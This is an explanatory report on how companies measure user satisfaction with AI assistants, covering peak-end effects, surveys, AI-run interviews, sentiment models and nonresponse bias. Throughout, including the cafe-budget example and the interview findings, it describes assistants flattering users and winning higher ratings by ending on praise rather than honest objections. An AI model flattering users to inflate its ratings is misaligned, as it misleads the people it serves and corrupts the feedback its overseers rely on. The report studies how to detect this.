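Studies of chatbots disagree about whether early or late turns better predict how users rate a session. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, paid people to chat with a bot, judge each of its six replies and then score the whole conversation from 1 to 5. Judgments of later replies generally predicted the final score better than judgments of earlier ones, as the peak-end rule would suggest. Chu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their model predicted users' session scores best when it gave more weight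 to the early turns. The results may differ because conversations in the first study opened with greetings, while people in the second came with a question and may have learned early on whether the assistant could answer it.

In a more controlled test, Følstad, Law and van As randomly assigned 257 people to have a customer-service chatbot break down on their first, second or third task, or on none. People's reactions differed markedly depending on which task failed. The Alexa Prize provides weaker evidence about endings. In *Tartan* (2018), conversations that finished with the bot's goodbye script, which checked that the user wanted to stop and exchanged pleasantries, got ratings 11 percent higher than those that Amazon's software cut off immediately. But the endings were not randomly assigned, and the people whose conversations ended abruptly may already have been fed up.

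Alexa Prize data can't establish whether people disregard a conversation's length when they rate it. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) found that ratings rose with the number of turns and eventually fell. But users decided when to stop, so long conversations may have received high ratings because people who were enjoying themselves kept talking.

This example shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose someone planning a cafe has two sessions with an assistant and privately scores each reply out of 5. On Monday the assistant does good work on the budget, then points out in its last reply that the expected sales won't cover the rent. The scores are 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2. On Tuesday the assistant is slow and muddled but finishes by declaring the plan ready for investors, and the scores are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5. The table compares three ways the user might reach a session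 score.

| How the user combines the six replies | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| More weight on early replies (6 for the first, down to 1 for the last) | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Average of the most intense reply and the last | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Here the most intense reply is the one whose score is furthest from the neutral 3, and on both days that score is 5. Monday rates higher by the first two methods and much lower by the third. If users follow the peak-end rule, an assistant could raise its session rating a lot by praising the user at the end, and lower it a lot by raising an objection there. Turn scores would not solve this, because the user also gave the objection a 2 and the praise a 5, but they would at least show a company which replies to read.

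### Rating each reply or the whole conversation

Smith and colleagues compared how well different kinds of ratings can be used to distinguish between two chatbots. They tested BlenderBot3B, a chatbot from Facebook's AI research group, against three similar models. One could give shorter replies, one was much smaller, and one had no training on purpose-built dialogue. For some ratings, people chose between two bots, either at every turn or after reading two whole conversations. For others, they talked to one bot at a time, marked each reply as good or not, and scored the whole conversation at the end.

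The table shows how often BlenderBot3B, which the researchers expected to be better, won on preference. A figure near 50 percent means the method barely distinguished the bots.

| How the other bot differed | Choice at each turn | Choice between whole conversations | Marks for each reply, one bot at a time | Score for whole conversation, one bot at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
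| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for every comparison. The bot without dialogue training often gave replies that made little sense in context, which was obvious to people who saw a better reply alongside during the conversation. Differences in length stood out when people could compare two bots directly. The difference in size was subtler, and ratings of whole conversations detected it slightly better than ratings of replies.

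The last two columns are the most relevant to a survey like Claude Code's, because ordinary users deal with one assistant at a time. In all three rows, the final score separated the bots better than the marks for individual replies did. The same was true when people judged how human or how interesting the bots were. This may be partly because the final score had five points, while each mark was a yes or no. However, final scores were less repeatable. Each conversation produced one final score and six marks, so the researchers had an average of 68 final scores and 411 marks.

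Ratings of individual replies can also mislead. BlenderBot3B did very poorly against the smaller model on the first turn, apparently because it was less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". A company that compared the bots only on their opening replies would have chosen the weaker one.

Session scores also depend on who is rating. In *Tartan*, users the bot classified as in a great mood gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher, on average, than those it classified as unhappy. The gap between the best and worst bots in Smith and colleagues' preference scores was only 0.9 points, also on a five-point scale. Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, found that more agreeable people tend to give higher ratings. Smith and colleagues noticed that scores varied with the day they collected them, so they tested all four bots at the same time.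 A company comparing two versions of an assistant should also test them at the same time and assign users at random, so that mood and personality affect both sets of scores about equally.

The chatbots in these studies were much weaker than current assistants. They forgot things, contradicted themselves and sometimes made no sense, so people had obvious faults to mark down. Even then, *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) noted that little was known about the link between turns and whole conversations. It did find that some measures of the bot's behavior and users' reactions tracked conversation ratings better than the number of turns did.

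Newer research on language models suggests that turn scores are useful but hard to get from anyone except the user. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, point out that a session score can't identify which reply caused the dissatisfaction. In the conversations they used, 90 people had planned things such as trips, recipes and gifts, and had rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 5. The researchers asked language models to predict the 6,474 ratings. If this worked, a company could find the bad replies without asking users for anything more.

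Models predicted users' ratings poorly. Predictions made without data on a user's earlier ratings had a correlation of about 0.2 at best with the user's actual ratings. Giving a model a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences raised the correlation to 0.36. A much simpler method, which reused a score from the same person's history, reached 0.33, so knowing how someone tends to rate was apparently almost as helpful as having a model study the reply.

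Human experts can also struggle to rate single turns. *DistressBench* (2026) tested how language models respond to people in crisis and had clinicians assess the conversations. The researchers measured the clinicians' agreement with kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.64 for judgments of the final reply but about 0.03 for turn-by-turn labels on the same conversations, and the researchers withdrew their analysis of how conversations got worse from turn to turn. The clinicians were not rating their own experience, and users may find it easier to say which reply annoyed them. Still, collecting more ratings per conversation doesn't help if raters can't apply the scale consistently.

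Combining ratings of individual replies with a final score for the session seems promising. When Smith and colleagues averaged the two, they could detect differences between bots a little sooner than with final scores alone, and much sooner than with reply ratings alone. Few real users would rate every reply, but a company could ask for a final score and then invite the user to click on the reply that influenced it most. With the user's permission to read that one reply, the company would learn what led to a 1 without reading the whole transcript. It could use the same method to check how many of the highest scores came from a useful answer and how many from a compliment.

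## Running longer surveys, diaries and interviews

Users rate a session before they have done much with the assistant's work. Someone who plans a cafe and rates the session that evening hasn't yet shown the budget to an accountant or signed a lease. A company can use a longer survey to ask what the assistant objected to, and follow up a month later to ask whether sales matched the forecast. It can also look for revealing combinations in one person's answers, such as high enjoyment, no remembered disagreement and a budget that later had to be redone.

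Longer surveys, diaries and interviews take up users' time. Some people ignore the invitation, some give up halfway, and some finish without thinking much about their answers.

### What each extra question costs

In 2009, Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak published an experiment in which they told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The longer the stated time, the fewer people started and finished. They also varied the position of the questions. People answered later questions faster, wrote less in text boxes and gave more uniform ratings in grids. A survey with a good completion rate can therefore still have poor answers near the end.

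Some survey respondents satisfice, which means they give an answer just good enough to move on. One form is straight-lining, where someone ticks the same column all the way down a grid. *HaTS* (Müller and Sedley, 2014) describes how Google tries to prevent satisficing in its Happiness Tracking Surveys, which ask people about a product while they are using it. Google asks each person to rate at most five tasks in a grid, and only the first question, on overall satisfaction, is compulsory. Marking the open questions "(Optional)" improved the answers without significantly reducing their number. Between 40 and 60 percent of respondents answer the open questions.

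Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for the company's own engineers and researchers, is much more demanding. It has 24 numbered questions, but three of them are grids covering 11 tasks each, from debugging to high-level planning, so completing it takes 54 separate entries. In one grid the left-hand column means that Claude reduced the time a task took, and in another it means that Claude reduced the amount produced. A tired employee who ticked the left column throughout would report working faster and producing less. Anthropic explains the direction above each grid, but people who answer this way probably don't read the explanations.

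The surveys that organizations can run inside Claude are far shorter, taking about 90 seconds according to Anthropic. Users see each survey once, at a natural break in their work, and answer one question at a time. Three of the four default questions ask for written answers, and 90 seconds allows about 22 seconds per question. The first question asks for the most valuable thing the user has done with Claude recently and how they could tell that Claude improved the outcome. Most people could write only a few words in 22 seconds.

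### Five formats compared

The burdens in this table are typical figures, and a company can make any of these formats shorter or longer.

| Format | Recall period | Typical burden | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey after a session | The session that just ended | One to five minutes, once | One overall impression influences every answer, and outcomes are still unknown |
| Repeated in-product survey | Up to a month | A few short pages, at most every 12 weeks | Heavy users are more likely to see the invitation |
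| Weekly panel | The past week | Five to ten minutes a week | Members drop out, or change because of the questions |
| Diary or experience sampling | The present moment or the past day | Several short prompts a day | People skip prompts, especially when busy |
| Interview | Anything from a day to years | 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, often longer with a person | People reconstruct the past and try to make a good impression |

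Happiness Tracking Surveys are the best-documented example of the repeated in-product survey. Google randomly divides a product's users into groups and invites a different group each week. It samples people instead of visits, which reduces the overrepresentation of people who visit several times a week. Nobody gets a second invitation for 12 weeks, so Google can invite at most about 8 percent of users in any week. Müller and Sedley often aim for 400 or 1,000 responses, which give margins of error of about 5 and 3 percentage points. The margin is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so halving it takes four times as many responses. It accounts only for random sampling error, not for errors caused by people misunderstanding the question.

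Google also added smiley faces to the satisfaction scale to make the survey easier to notice and attract more answers. *To Smiley, Or Not To Smiley* describes this change and Google's later study of how users interpreted the faces.

Repeating a survey can show whether a reaction is brief or lasting. When Google relaunched Drive with a new design, it compared average satisfaction in the weeks before and after to see how strongly users reacted and for how long. A company that made its assistant less flattering could do the same. If satisfaction fell for three weeks and then recovered, users might have adjusted to the new tone, or the people who missed the praise might have left.

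A survey that samples different people each time can't distinguish between these explanations. The monthly survey of Claude users that Anthropic (2026) began in April also uses a new random sample each month. If half of users came to trust Claude more and half came to trust it less, the average might not change.

A panel would show both changes, because it questions the same people repeatedly, as researchers did in a three-week experiment on flattery. Panels usually suffer from dropout. If 90 percent of the remaining members answer each week, only 43 percent are left after eight weeks. Dissatisfied people may leave first, which raises average satisfaction even if nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person's latest answer with their first avoids this error, although it leaves out everyone who quit. The questions can also change how members see the assistant, since someone who has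 to report every Friday whether it disagreed with them may start noticing that it never does.

Experience sampling prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing and how they feel, which shortens the recall period to almost nothing. *Psychology Trends*, a blog post, describes a Harvard project called Track Your Happiness that sent people three surveys a day by default. Each took about three minutes, for a total of about an hour a week. In the day reconstruction method, people keep a diary that divides the previous day into episodes and describes how they felt during each one. Ludwigs (2018) notes that guidelines from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, recommend either or both methods for measuring experienced well-being, which is how people feel as they go through their day.

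These methods suit questions about mood, such as whether people feel lonelier on evenings they spend talking to a chatbot. They are less useful for detecting flattery. A cafe owner who believes a chatbot's flattery will sincerely report being satisfied every evening until an accountant points out the problem. Prompting the owner more often would only measure that satisfaction more precisely.

### Questions that ask too much of memory

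Müller and Sedley ask on how many days in the last month someone used a product, because asking about a specific period worked better in their experiments than asking about "typical" use. They argue that memory bias does not affect answers people give while using the product. This seems too optimistic for a question about the whole month, which people still have to answer by remembering or guessing. Müller and Sedley recommend taking such facts directly from the company's records where possible.

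The *Claude at Work Survey* asks Anthropic employees what percentage of their work involved AI tools 12 months ago, and how those tools affected their productivity at the time. Few people could look this up, so they would probably start from their current use and subtract however much they feel things have changed. An employee who thinks Claude has transformed their job would then report a low starting point, and the survey would appear to confirm the transformation. Asking about current use twice, a year apart, would be much better. Anthropic already asks for names, so it could match the two sets of answers.

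Most of the percentage questions offer five bands: 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and 80–100. Broad bands suit people who know the answer only roughly, because they don't have to invent a figure like 37 percent. But the bands are too coarse for measuring change. If someone chooses 20–40 for last year and 60–80 for today, the increase could be anywhere from 20 to 60 points, while a rise from 41 to 59 percent doesn't show up at all because both figures fall in the same band. The bands also share endpoints, so someone whose answer is exactly 40 percent could choose either 20–40 or 40–60.

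Anthropic asks employees what share of their work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", which requires them to imagine the past year without it. They can explain their answer in an optional text box, and the explanation may be more informative than the percentage. An engineer might write that they built a small dashboard nobody would have had time to make, whereas 40–60% on its own could mean dashboards, extra tests or work that didn't need doing. Anthropic also asks employees to forecast the next 12 months and acknowledges that this may be hard.

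The default questions for organizations have a similar problem. The first asks users to compare their result with what they would have had without Claude, a comparison most of them have probably never made, and it is worded as if Claude's version were better. Users could more easily answer a question about one recent event, such as "Think of the last document you finished with Claude. Have you had to correct anything in it since?"

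Companies can check some answers against usage records, though the two may not measure the same thing. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 survey respondents to samples of up to 20 of their recent sessions. It also compared the share of their work that respondents thought AI could do with the share of tasks in their occupation that Anthropic had seen people do with Claude. Respondents' estimates were consistently higher. They weren't necessarily exaggerating, because AI may be able to do work that nobody has yet given it. Anthropic also notes that people don't do every task in their occupation, and that heavy users were overrepresented in the survey.

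Some questions, such as whether people learn more with AI, may be impossible to answer from memory. In the report's survey, 68 percent of people said they do, and those who delegated more to Claude said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that skills can erode even while people report learning more.

### What people write in the box

Researchers usually analyze open-ended answers by coding them, which means sorting them into categories. At Google, people code a few hundred comments by hand and then rank the complaints by frequency. When there are thousands of comments, they code a random selection.

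*Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (Loop, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly automatic system at SAP, a business software company. The researchers created ten topic labels, such as usability, errors and licensing, and trained a model on 8,757 hand-labeled comments. Of the comments the model labeled as usability, 69 percent belonged there, and it found 60 percent of all usability comments. It performed worst on the catch-all category "Other", where it found only 42 percent. A comment like "It agrees with everything I say" doesn't fit neatly under any of the specific labels, so a company worried about flattery would need to add a label for it and train the model on plenty of examples.

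Loop and colleagues also compared people's written comments with how satisfied they said they were. In a survey about tutorials, 47 percent of the negative comments came from people who had rated their likelihood of recommending the tutorial at 9 or 10 out of 10. In a survey about applications, 22 percent of the negative comments came from people who were satisfied or very satisfied. Positive comments nearly always came from satisfied people.

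The wording probably explains some of the gap between the two surveys. SAP asked tutorial users how it could improve the tutorial, so even someone who liked it might sound negative when answering. It asked application users only to describe their experience. Even so, more than a fifth of the negative comments in that survey came from people who liked the product. Loop and colleagues suggest that such people describe a particular fault because they hope someone will fix it.

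Only about 12 percent of respondents in the tutorial survey and 7 percent in the application survey left a written comment, and they were less satisfied than respondents as a whole. Negative comments were about four times as long as positive ones, which often amounted to "It's great."

When the SAP team first asked a language model to summarize all the comments on a product, the summaries gave too much weight to complaints and often included claims that no comment supported. The team got better results by having the model summarize one topic at a time and list the comments behind each summary, so that a person could check them. The team doesn't produce summaries for products with fewer than 20 comments.

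Mismatches between comments and scores could help a company find flattery. For example, a user might give an assistant top marks but write that it never tells them when they're wrong. A company that read comments only from people who gave low scores would miss this evidence.

### Interviews conducted by AI

Human interviewers can ask people to explain their answers, which a text box in a survey doesn't allow, but interviewing a thousand people takes them months. Anthropic Interviewer is a version of Claude that conducts the interviews. Researchers set the goals, and Claude drafts a plan for them to edit. Claude then chats with each participant, adapting its follow-up questions to their answers. Afterward, Claude and the researchers analyze the transcripts.

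In its first large test, Anthropic (2025) used the tool to interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. In these interviews, 65 percent of people said AI's main role in their work was augmentation, meaning that they worked on tasks together with it. In Anthropic's records of Claude use, only 47 percent of tasks fit that description. The difference may arise because people like to think of themselves as collaborators. But the interviews and the records also covered different people, some participants may have used other companies' assistants, and users may edit Claude's work after the chat ends.

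Almost 98 percent of participants rated their satisfaction with the format at 5 or more out of 7, and 99 percent said they would recommend it. But Anthropic didn't compare the tool with a human interviewer or an ordinary questionnaire. The ratings also don't show that participants were candid. Anthropic acknowledges that participants could have answered differently because they knew they were talking to an AI about their use of AI.

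The second study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, was much larger. It covers interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries over one week in December 2025. Many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. A fixed questionnaire could easily have missed this. But the follow-up question may also have encouraged loftier answers, since few people will tell an interviewer that they would use the time they saved to do more of the same work.

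Claude then categorized the transcripts, including by whether people had experienced a problem themselves or only expected it. About 17 percent worried that AI would weaken people's thinking, and 46 percent of those had seen it happen firsthand. Separating experienced problems from expected ones is worth copying because they are different kinds of evidence.

About 11 percent of interviewees raised concerns about sycophancy. One American said that Claude had "reinforced my inaccurate view" of problems in their family and should have been more critical. That person had since recognized the flattery, but other flattered users may not have. Conversely, some of the 11 percent may have been worried about AI in general without having been flattered themselves. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Claude flatters people. The interviewees were also active users who had found Claude worth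 continuing to use, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns.

An AI interviewer can introduce flattery of its own. If it greets every opinion as insightful, people will probably give more of the same. Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, instructed their chatbot to acknowledge answers neutrally, which seems a sensible precaution. They randomly divided 64 people into groups that each got one kind of follow-up question about stress caused by technology:

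| Type of follow-up | Example |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Can you describe in detail what you were doing when you felt stressed?" |
| Idiographic | Can you give a recent example of when this happened? |
| Clarifying | What does "stressful" mean to you? |
| Explanatory | "Why do you believe that technology can be stressful?" |

Explanatory ("why") questions drew the most messages, 404 compared with 228 for the request for an example, but the answers were less relevant, specific and clear. For someone investigating an assistant's flattery, "Can you remember a time when it should have disagreed with you?" will probably work better than "Why do you trust it?"

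The experiment compared different kinds of follow-up, but no group answered an ordinary survey. Jacobsen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which chatbots got better answers than conventional questionnaires. Their own results suggest that a chatbot doesn't prevent fatigue. Participants sent 581 messages in the first of three stages, 422 in the second and 284 in the last. The stages had different tasks, so fatigue may not be the only reason for the decline, but the answers also became less specific.

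Interview studies could eventually become panels, in which researchers interview the same people more than once. They could, for example, ask the person planning a cafe what happened with the lease. Anthropic says it may compare the answers of people who take part in more than one study, and may combine interviews with summaries of how participants use Claude. In March 2026 it announced a smaller study of Claude's effects on well-being over time.

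### When an AI writes the answer

Participants can also use language models to answer surveys, which is a particular problem for open-ended questions. When Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed people from a popular platform for recruiting research participants, 34 percent said they had used language models to help answer such questions. That figure counts people who had used a model at all, not the share of answers that models wrote. It could be much lower for unpaid surveys inside a product.

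Much of the difference comes from how respondents are paid. According to Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, people on many commercial survey sites can sign up for as many surveys as they like and collect a small reward for each. This encourages some to rush, lie about who they are or automate the work. SSRS, a survey company, warns that such respondents can include AI bots, and that such bad data often makes results look too positive.

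Pew tested three ways of screening the same 11,114 respondents in November 2024:

| Screening method | Respondents who passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trap questions that catch careless or false answers | 9,151 | 82% |
| A commercial automated screening system | 5,745 | 52% |
| Matching people to voter records | 3,977 | 36% |

Stricter screening wasn't always better. Pew Research Center found that trap questions nearly eliminated yea-saying, the habit of answering yes to everything, but voter matching made it worse. Trap questions may not work against AI, however. In a 2025 paper, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks.

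Pew also had GPT-4o sort answers to an open-ended question into categories, one of which was "Probable AI". The instructions listed signs such as very good grammar, hypothetical phrasing and repetition of the question, along with giveaways like "As an AI". GPT-4o agreed with human coders on 89 percent of the answers. But Pew added the AI category after the human coding was complete, so that figure doesn't show how well the method detects AI-written text. Some of the listed signs would also fit a careful, formal writer.

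A company that surveys its own users has some protection, because it chooses whom to invite, doesn't need to pay them, and can limit the number of answers per account. But its users already have an AI assistant open, and some will ask it to write their comments. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from language models were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT existed. If users let a flattering assistant describe their experience, the company may receive praise when the users themselves would have mentioned a problem.

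## Allowing for the users who do not answer

Most users never tell a company what they think of its assistant. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analyzed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. The developers took about 36,000 turns in about 6,300 conversations. They pressed a thumbs button for about 200 turns, or 0.6 percent, and did so in 2 percent of conversations. Survey response rates can be just as low. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a rate of around 0.6 percent for a survey inside a product.

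A company with so few answers can look for signs of satisfaction in everyone's conversations. It can also calculate how misleading the answers might be, given what it knows or assumes about the people who didn't answer.

### Reading satisfaction from the next message

Nam and colleagues wanted a signal that required nothing extra from developers, so they had a language model judge the tone of each message a developer sent after a reply. Messages like "Thanks, that fixed the build error" or "this doesn't work" probably show whether the developer was happy with the previous reply. Developers also paste in error messages, which sound negative whatever the developer feels, so the researchers removed those and had the model judge the remaining text again.

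The model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8 percent of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. Most of it was negative. Two of the researchers then labeled a sample of 50 turns from each category, and the model's labels matched theirs 75 percent of the time. The rate was 85 percent for negative turns, 69 percent for positive ones, and 75 percent for neutral ones. The model labeled three-quarters of all turns neutral, so if a quarter of those labels were wrong, it missed more than twice as many reactions as it found.

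Developers whose messages were more positive in one four-week period were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was 0.15, so message positivity accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in who used it again.

The method also cannot show how a user reacted to the last reply in a conversation, because no message follows it. It therefore cannot distinguish a developer who leaves with working code from one who gives up.

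The 75 percent figure compares the model with other people reading the text, who may not know how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. It tested how well several methods could identify the user messages that came straight after such a reply, which made up 17.8 percent of the 824 messages. The score was roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow a dissatisfying reply, averaged over looser and stricter cutoffs, so random guessing would score 17.8 percent. GPT-5.1 scored about 26 percent from the user's message alone, and the best methods reached about 33 percent.

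Dissatisfied people don't always sound dissatisfied, which is part of the difficulty. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop, disliked the result and replied only "SHORTER". Even people can struggle with such judgments. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations, reports that human annotators barely agreed on interaction quality, with a kappa of 0.13. Nam and colleagues' two labelers reached 0.72, but their sample had far more clearly positive and negative turns than ordinary use.

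None of this gets around flattery. A user who believes a compliment will probably write a cheerful next message.

### Having a model score every session

A language model can also read a whole session and predict the rating the user would have given. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) did this for 8,880 customer-care sessions at a consumer-goods company, including recorded phone calls and chats with an automated assistant. Customers had rated only 537 of the sessions, about 6 percent. GPT-4.1 read each transcript without seeing any rating and predicted the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5.

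GPT-4.1's predictions averaged 3.62 for the rated sessions and 2.91 for the unrated ones. Because both averages come from the model, a difference between how customers and the model use the scale can't explain the gap. Hong and Potteiger sometimes describe the first as the survey's figure, though customers didn't supply it, and the second as the figure for all sessions, though that average works out at about 2.95.

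The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with customers' own ratings, and its overestimates and underestimates almost canceled out. The correlation rises to 0.91 when sessions where the prediction and rating differed by two points or more are excluded. But this removes the model's worst mistakes after finding them, and Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that it doesn't validate the method.

GPT-4.1 also gave separate scores for how the agent behaved, whether the problem was resolved, how good the product was and how much effort the customer had to make. Most of these scores were strongly correlated. The overall satisfaction score had a correlation of 0.94 with resolution, 0.85 with the agent's behavior and −0.84 with effort. This resembles the halo effect in people's ratings. Using the separate scores alongside the overall one did not improve predictions of customers' ratings.

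Hong and Potteiger read all 83 chats in which the predicted rating was at least two points away from the customer's. The prediction was too high in 39 of them. In 23 of those, the automated assistant was fluent and polite but never finished what the customer had asked for. When one customer changed the subject and asked how to train a pet to sit, the assistant carried on with the previous topic. GPT-4.1 predicted a 4, but the customer gave a 1. A model that gives high ratings to polite but unsuccessful chats would probably also overrate a charming, flattering assistant.

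The model made the opposite mistake when an assistant couldn't solve a problem but passed it on smoothly. A customer who asked to speak to a human gave a rating of 5, but the model predicted a 2.

It is hard to say how much of the 0.71-point gap between rated and unrated sessions is real. Hong and Potteiger could check the model only against customers who had left a rating, so its accuracy for other customers is unknown. At least 432 of the 537 rated sessions were chats, while the unrated ones included phone calls, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between chats and calls. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the finding that surveys overlook most unhappy customers, because their company, Dimension Labs, sells this kind of analysis, which is an alternative to surveys. *What Is Customer Observability?* (Potteiger, 2025) promotes the company's predicted scores for satisfaction,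 effort and resolution.

### Users who have already left

A survey of current users leaves out everyone who gave up on the assistant. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study from Apple, worked out how much this could inflate measured satisfaction.

Suppose N people used an assistant last month and a share s of them were satisfied. Satisfied users come back this month with probability p. Dissatisfied users come back with a lower probability, p − Δp. Another N′ people, who skipped last month, also return. Xiu and colleagues assume that the same share s of this group is satisfied. This month's active users are then:

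satisfied = spN + sN′

dissatisfied = (1 − s)(p − Δp)N + (1 − s)N′

Adding the two gives the total:

total = pN + N′ − (1 − s)ΔpN

Xiu and colleagues also assume that usage is steady, so that pN + N′ is roughly equal to N. Dividing the satisfied users by the total then gives a simple result:

measured satisfaction ≈ s / (1 − (1 − s)Δp)

If 60 percent of users are actually satisfied and Δp is 0.3, measured satisfaction is 0.6/0.88, or 68 percent. The company would see this inflated figure even if every active user answered its survey.

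The formula leaves out new users and assumes that nobody changes their mind between the two months. It also works best when Δp is small, and 0.3 is not very small. If the number of active users stays the same from month to month, the measured figure is 67 percent instead of 68, so the approximation introduces little error here. The assumption about returning users is more doubtful, since people who skipped a month may well have been less satisfied than those who didn't.

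Apple's measurements suggest a much smaller Δp, at least for a single bad answer. Xiu and colleagues compared about 14,000 voice-assistant users by whether one randomly chosen response had been helpful, adjusting for differences such as earlier activity. The effect of an unhelpful response was largest about a day later, when it reduced the chance that the user had returned by 3.2 percentage points, and it faded within about a week. With a Δp of 0.032, true satisfaction of 60 percent would be measured as 61 percent. A Δp of 0.3 would probably require repeated disappointments or one serious failure.

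The people who stay may also make simpler requests. Xiu and colleagues found that new users phrased their requests in more varied and complex ways than existing users, and that the difference shrank over several months. Some of those with unusual requests left, while others seem to have learned what the assistant could handle. About 20 percent of the more complex requests got an unhelpful response, compared with about 7 percent of the simpler ones. Satisfaction could therefore rise even if the assistant did not improve. Someone planning a cafe might stop asking about taxes after one bad answer, use the assistant only for menu descriptions, and rate those sessions highly.

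A company can reduce this bias by sampling from everyone who used the assistant over a longer period, including people who have since stopped. It has to reach those who stopped by email or another route outside the product. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* describes a survey that was meant to represent people active in the past six months but sampled only monthly users, so the most active people were more likely to be invited.

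### How far off the answers could be

Even among people who receive an invitation, satisfied and dissatisfied users may answer at different rates. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 10 percent of satisfied users and 5 percent of dissatisfied users answer, the company gets 60 favorable answers and 20 unfavorable ones. It would report that 75 percent of users are satisfied when 60 percent are.

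If a is the response rate of satisfied users and b is the response rate of dissatisfied users, then:

measured satisfaction = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

The error depends on the ratio of a to b, not on how high the two rates are. If reminders raised the rates to 80 and 40 percent, the company would have 640 answers instead of 80, but measured satisfaction would still be 75 percent. Reminders reduce the error only if they bring the ratio closer to 1.

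The company can't see this ratio in its own results. The table shows what a survey result of 75 percent could mean.

| How often satisfied users answer, compared with dissatisfied users | True satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 86% |
| Equally often | 75% |
| Twice as often | 60% |
| Three times as often | 50% |
| Five times as often | 38% |

For ratings on a scale, the true average combines the people who answered with the people who didn't. If r is the response rate:

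true average = r × (average of those who answered) + (1 − r) × (average of those who did not)

In a survey with figures like those in the customer-care study, 6 percent of customers answer and give an average of 3.62 out of 5. If everyone else would have given a 1, the true average is 0.06 × 3.62 + 0.94 × 1, or about 1.16. If everyone else would have given a 5, it is about 4.92. Without an assumption about the other 94 percent, the company can narrow this range only by getting more of them to answer. It would need a response rate of 75 percent to narrow the range to a width of one point.

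It may be more useful to ask what it would take to overturn a particular conclusion than to assume that all silent users are satisfied or all are dissatisfied, since neither is likely. *Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023) does this for statistical tests by calculating how many additional cases would reverse the result, and applies the method to a customer satisfaction survey. The same idea works for a simple percentage. If 6 percent of users answer and 75 percent of those are satisfied, the company might conclude that most of its users are satisfied. That would be wrong if fewer than about 48 percent of the silent users were satisfied, which is quite possible.

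*Worst Case Resistance Testing* also argues that nobody can correct this kind of bias without data from the people who didn't take part. The company could pick a few hundred of them at random and try much harder to reach them, with personal messages or a payment. If most of them reply, the company can use their average for all the silent users in the formula above. It would probably learn more from this than from thousands of extra answers from people who were already willing to respond.

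### Why weighting often fails

The usual correction for nonresponse is weighting, in which answers from underrepresented groups count for more. Suppose half of an assistant's 1,000 users are heavy users, of whom 80 percent are satisfied, and half are light users, of whom 40 percent are satisfied. True satisfaction is 60 percent. If 12 percent of heavy users and 4 percent of light users answer, regardless of how they feel, the company gets 60 answers from heavy users and 20 from light users, and the raw result is 70 percent. Since the company knows that each group makes up half of its users, it can average 80 and 40 percent to get the correct figure of 60.

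This works because, within each group, the people who answer are as satisfied as those who don't. Suppose instead that, in both groups, 10 percent of satisfied users answer and 5 percent of dissatisfied users do.

| Group | Favorable answers | Unfavorable answers | Measured satisfaction | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 heavy users | 40 | 5 | 89% | 80% |
| 500 light users | 20 | 15 | 57% | 40% |
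| Everyone, unweighted | 60 | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| Everyone, weighted | 60 | 20 | 73% | 60% |

Weighting removes only 2 of the 15 points of error, because satisfied users are overrepresented within each group. Adding age, country or occupation would not fix this unless they explained why satisfied people answer more often.

Auerbach (2025) argues in *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* that this happens in a large survey of US government workers. In 2022, about a third of the employees answered, and 31 percent of those were not satisfied with their organization. The survey's standard weighting, which uses characteristics such as agency, age, sex and location, raises the figure to 34 percent. Auerbach estimates that the true figure is about 20 percent.

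The estimate relies on when people answered. When the survey opened, just under 35 percent of each day's respondents were dissatisfied, and six weeks later just under 27 percent were. According to Auerbach, dissatisfied employees were about twice as likely as satisfied ones to answer on any given day, so fewer of them were left to answer later.

This method requires the ratio between the two groups' response rates to stay fairly stable. If satisfied employees took longer to respond, the share of dissatisfied respondents could fall even if the 34 percent figure were right. Auerbach considers a stable ratio the simplest explanation and found similar patterns across agencies and in two other years. A company could try the method on an emailed survey that stays open for weeks, but it would not work well for a prompt that people answer within seconds or not at all.

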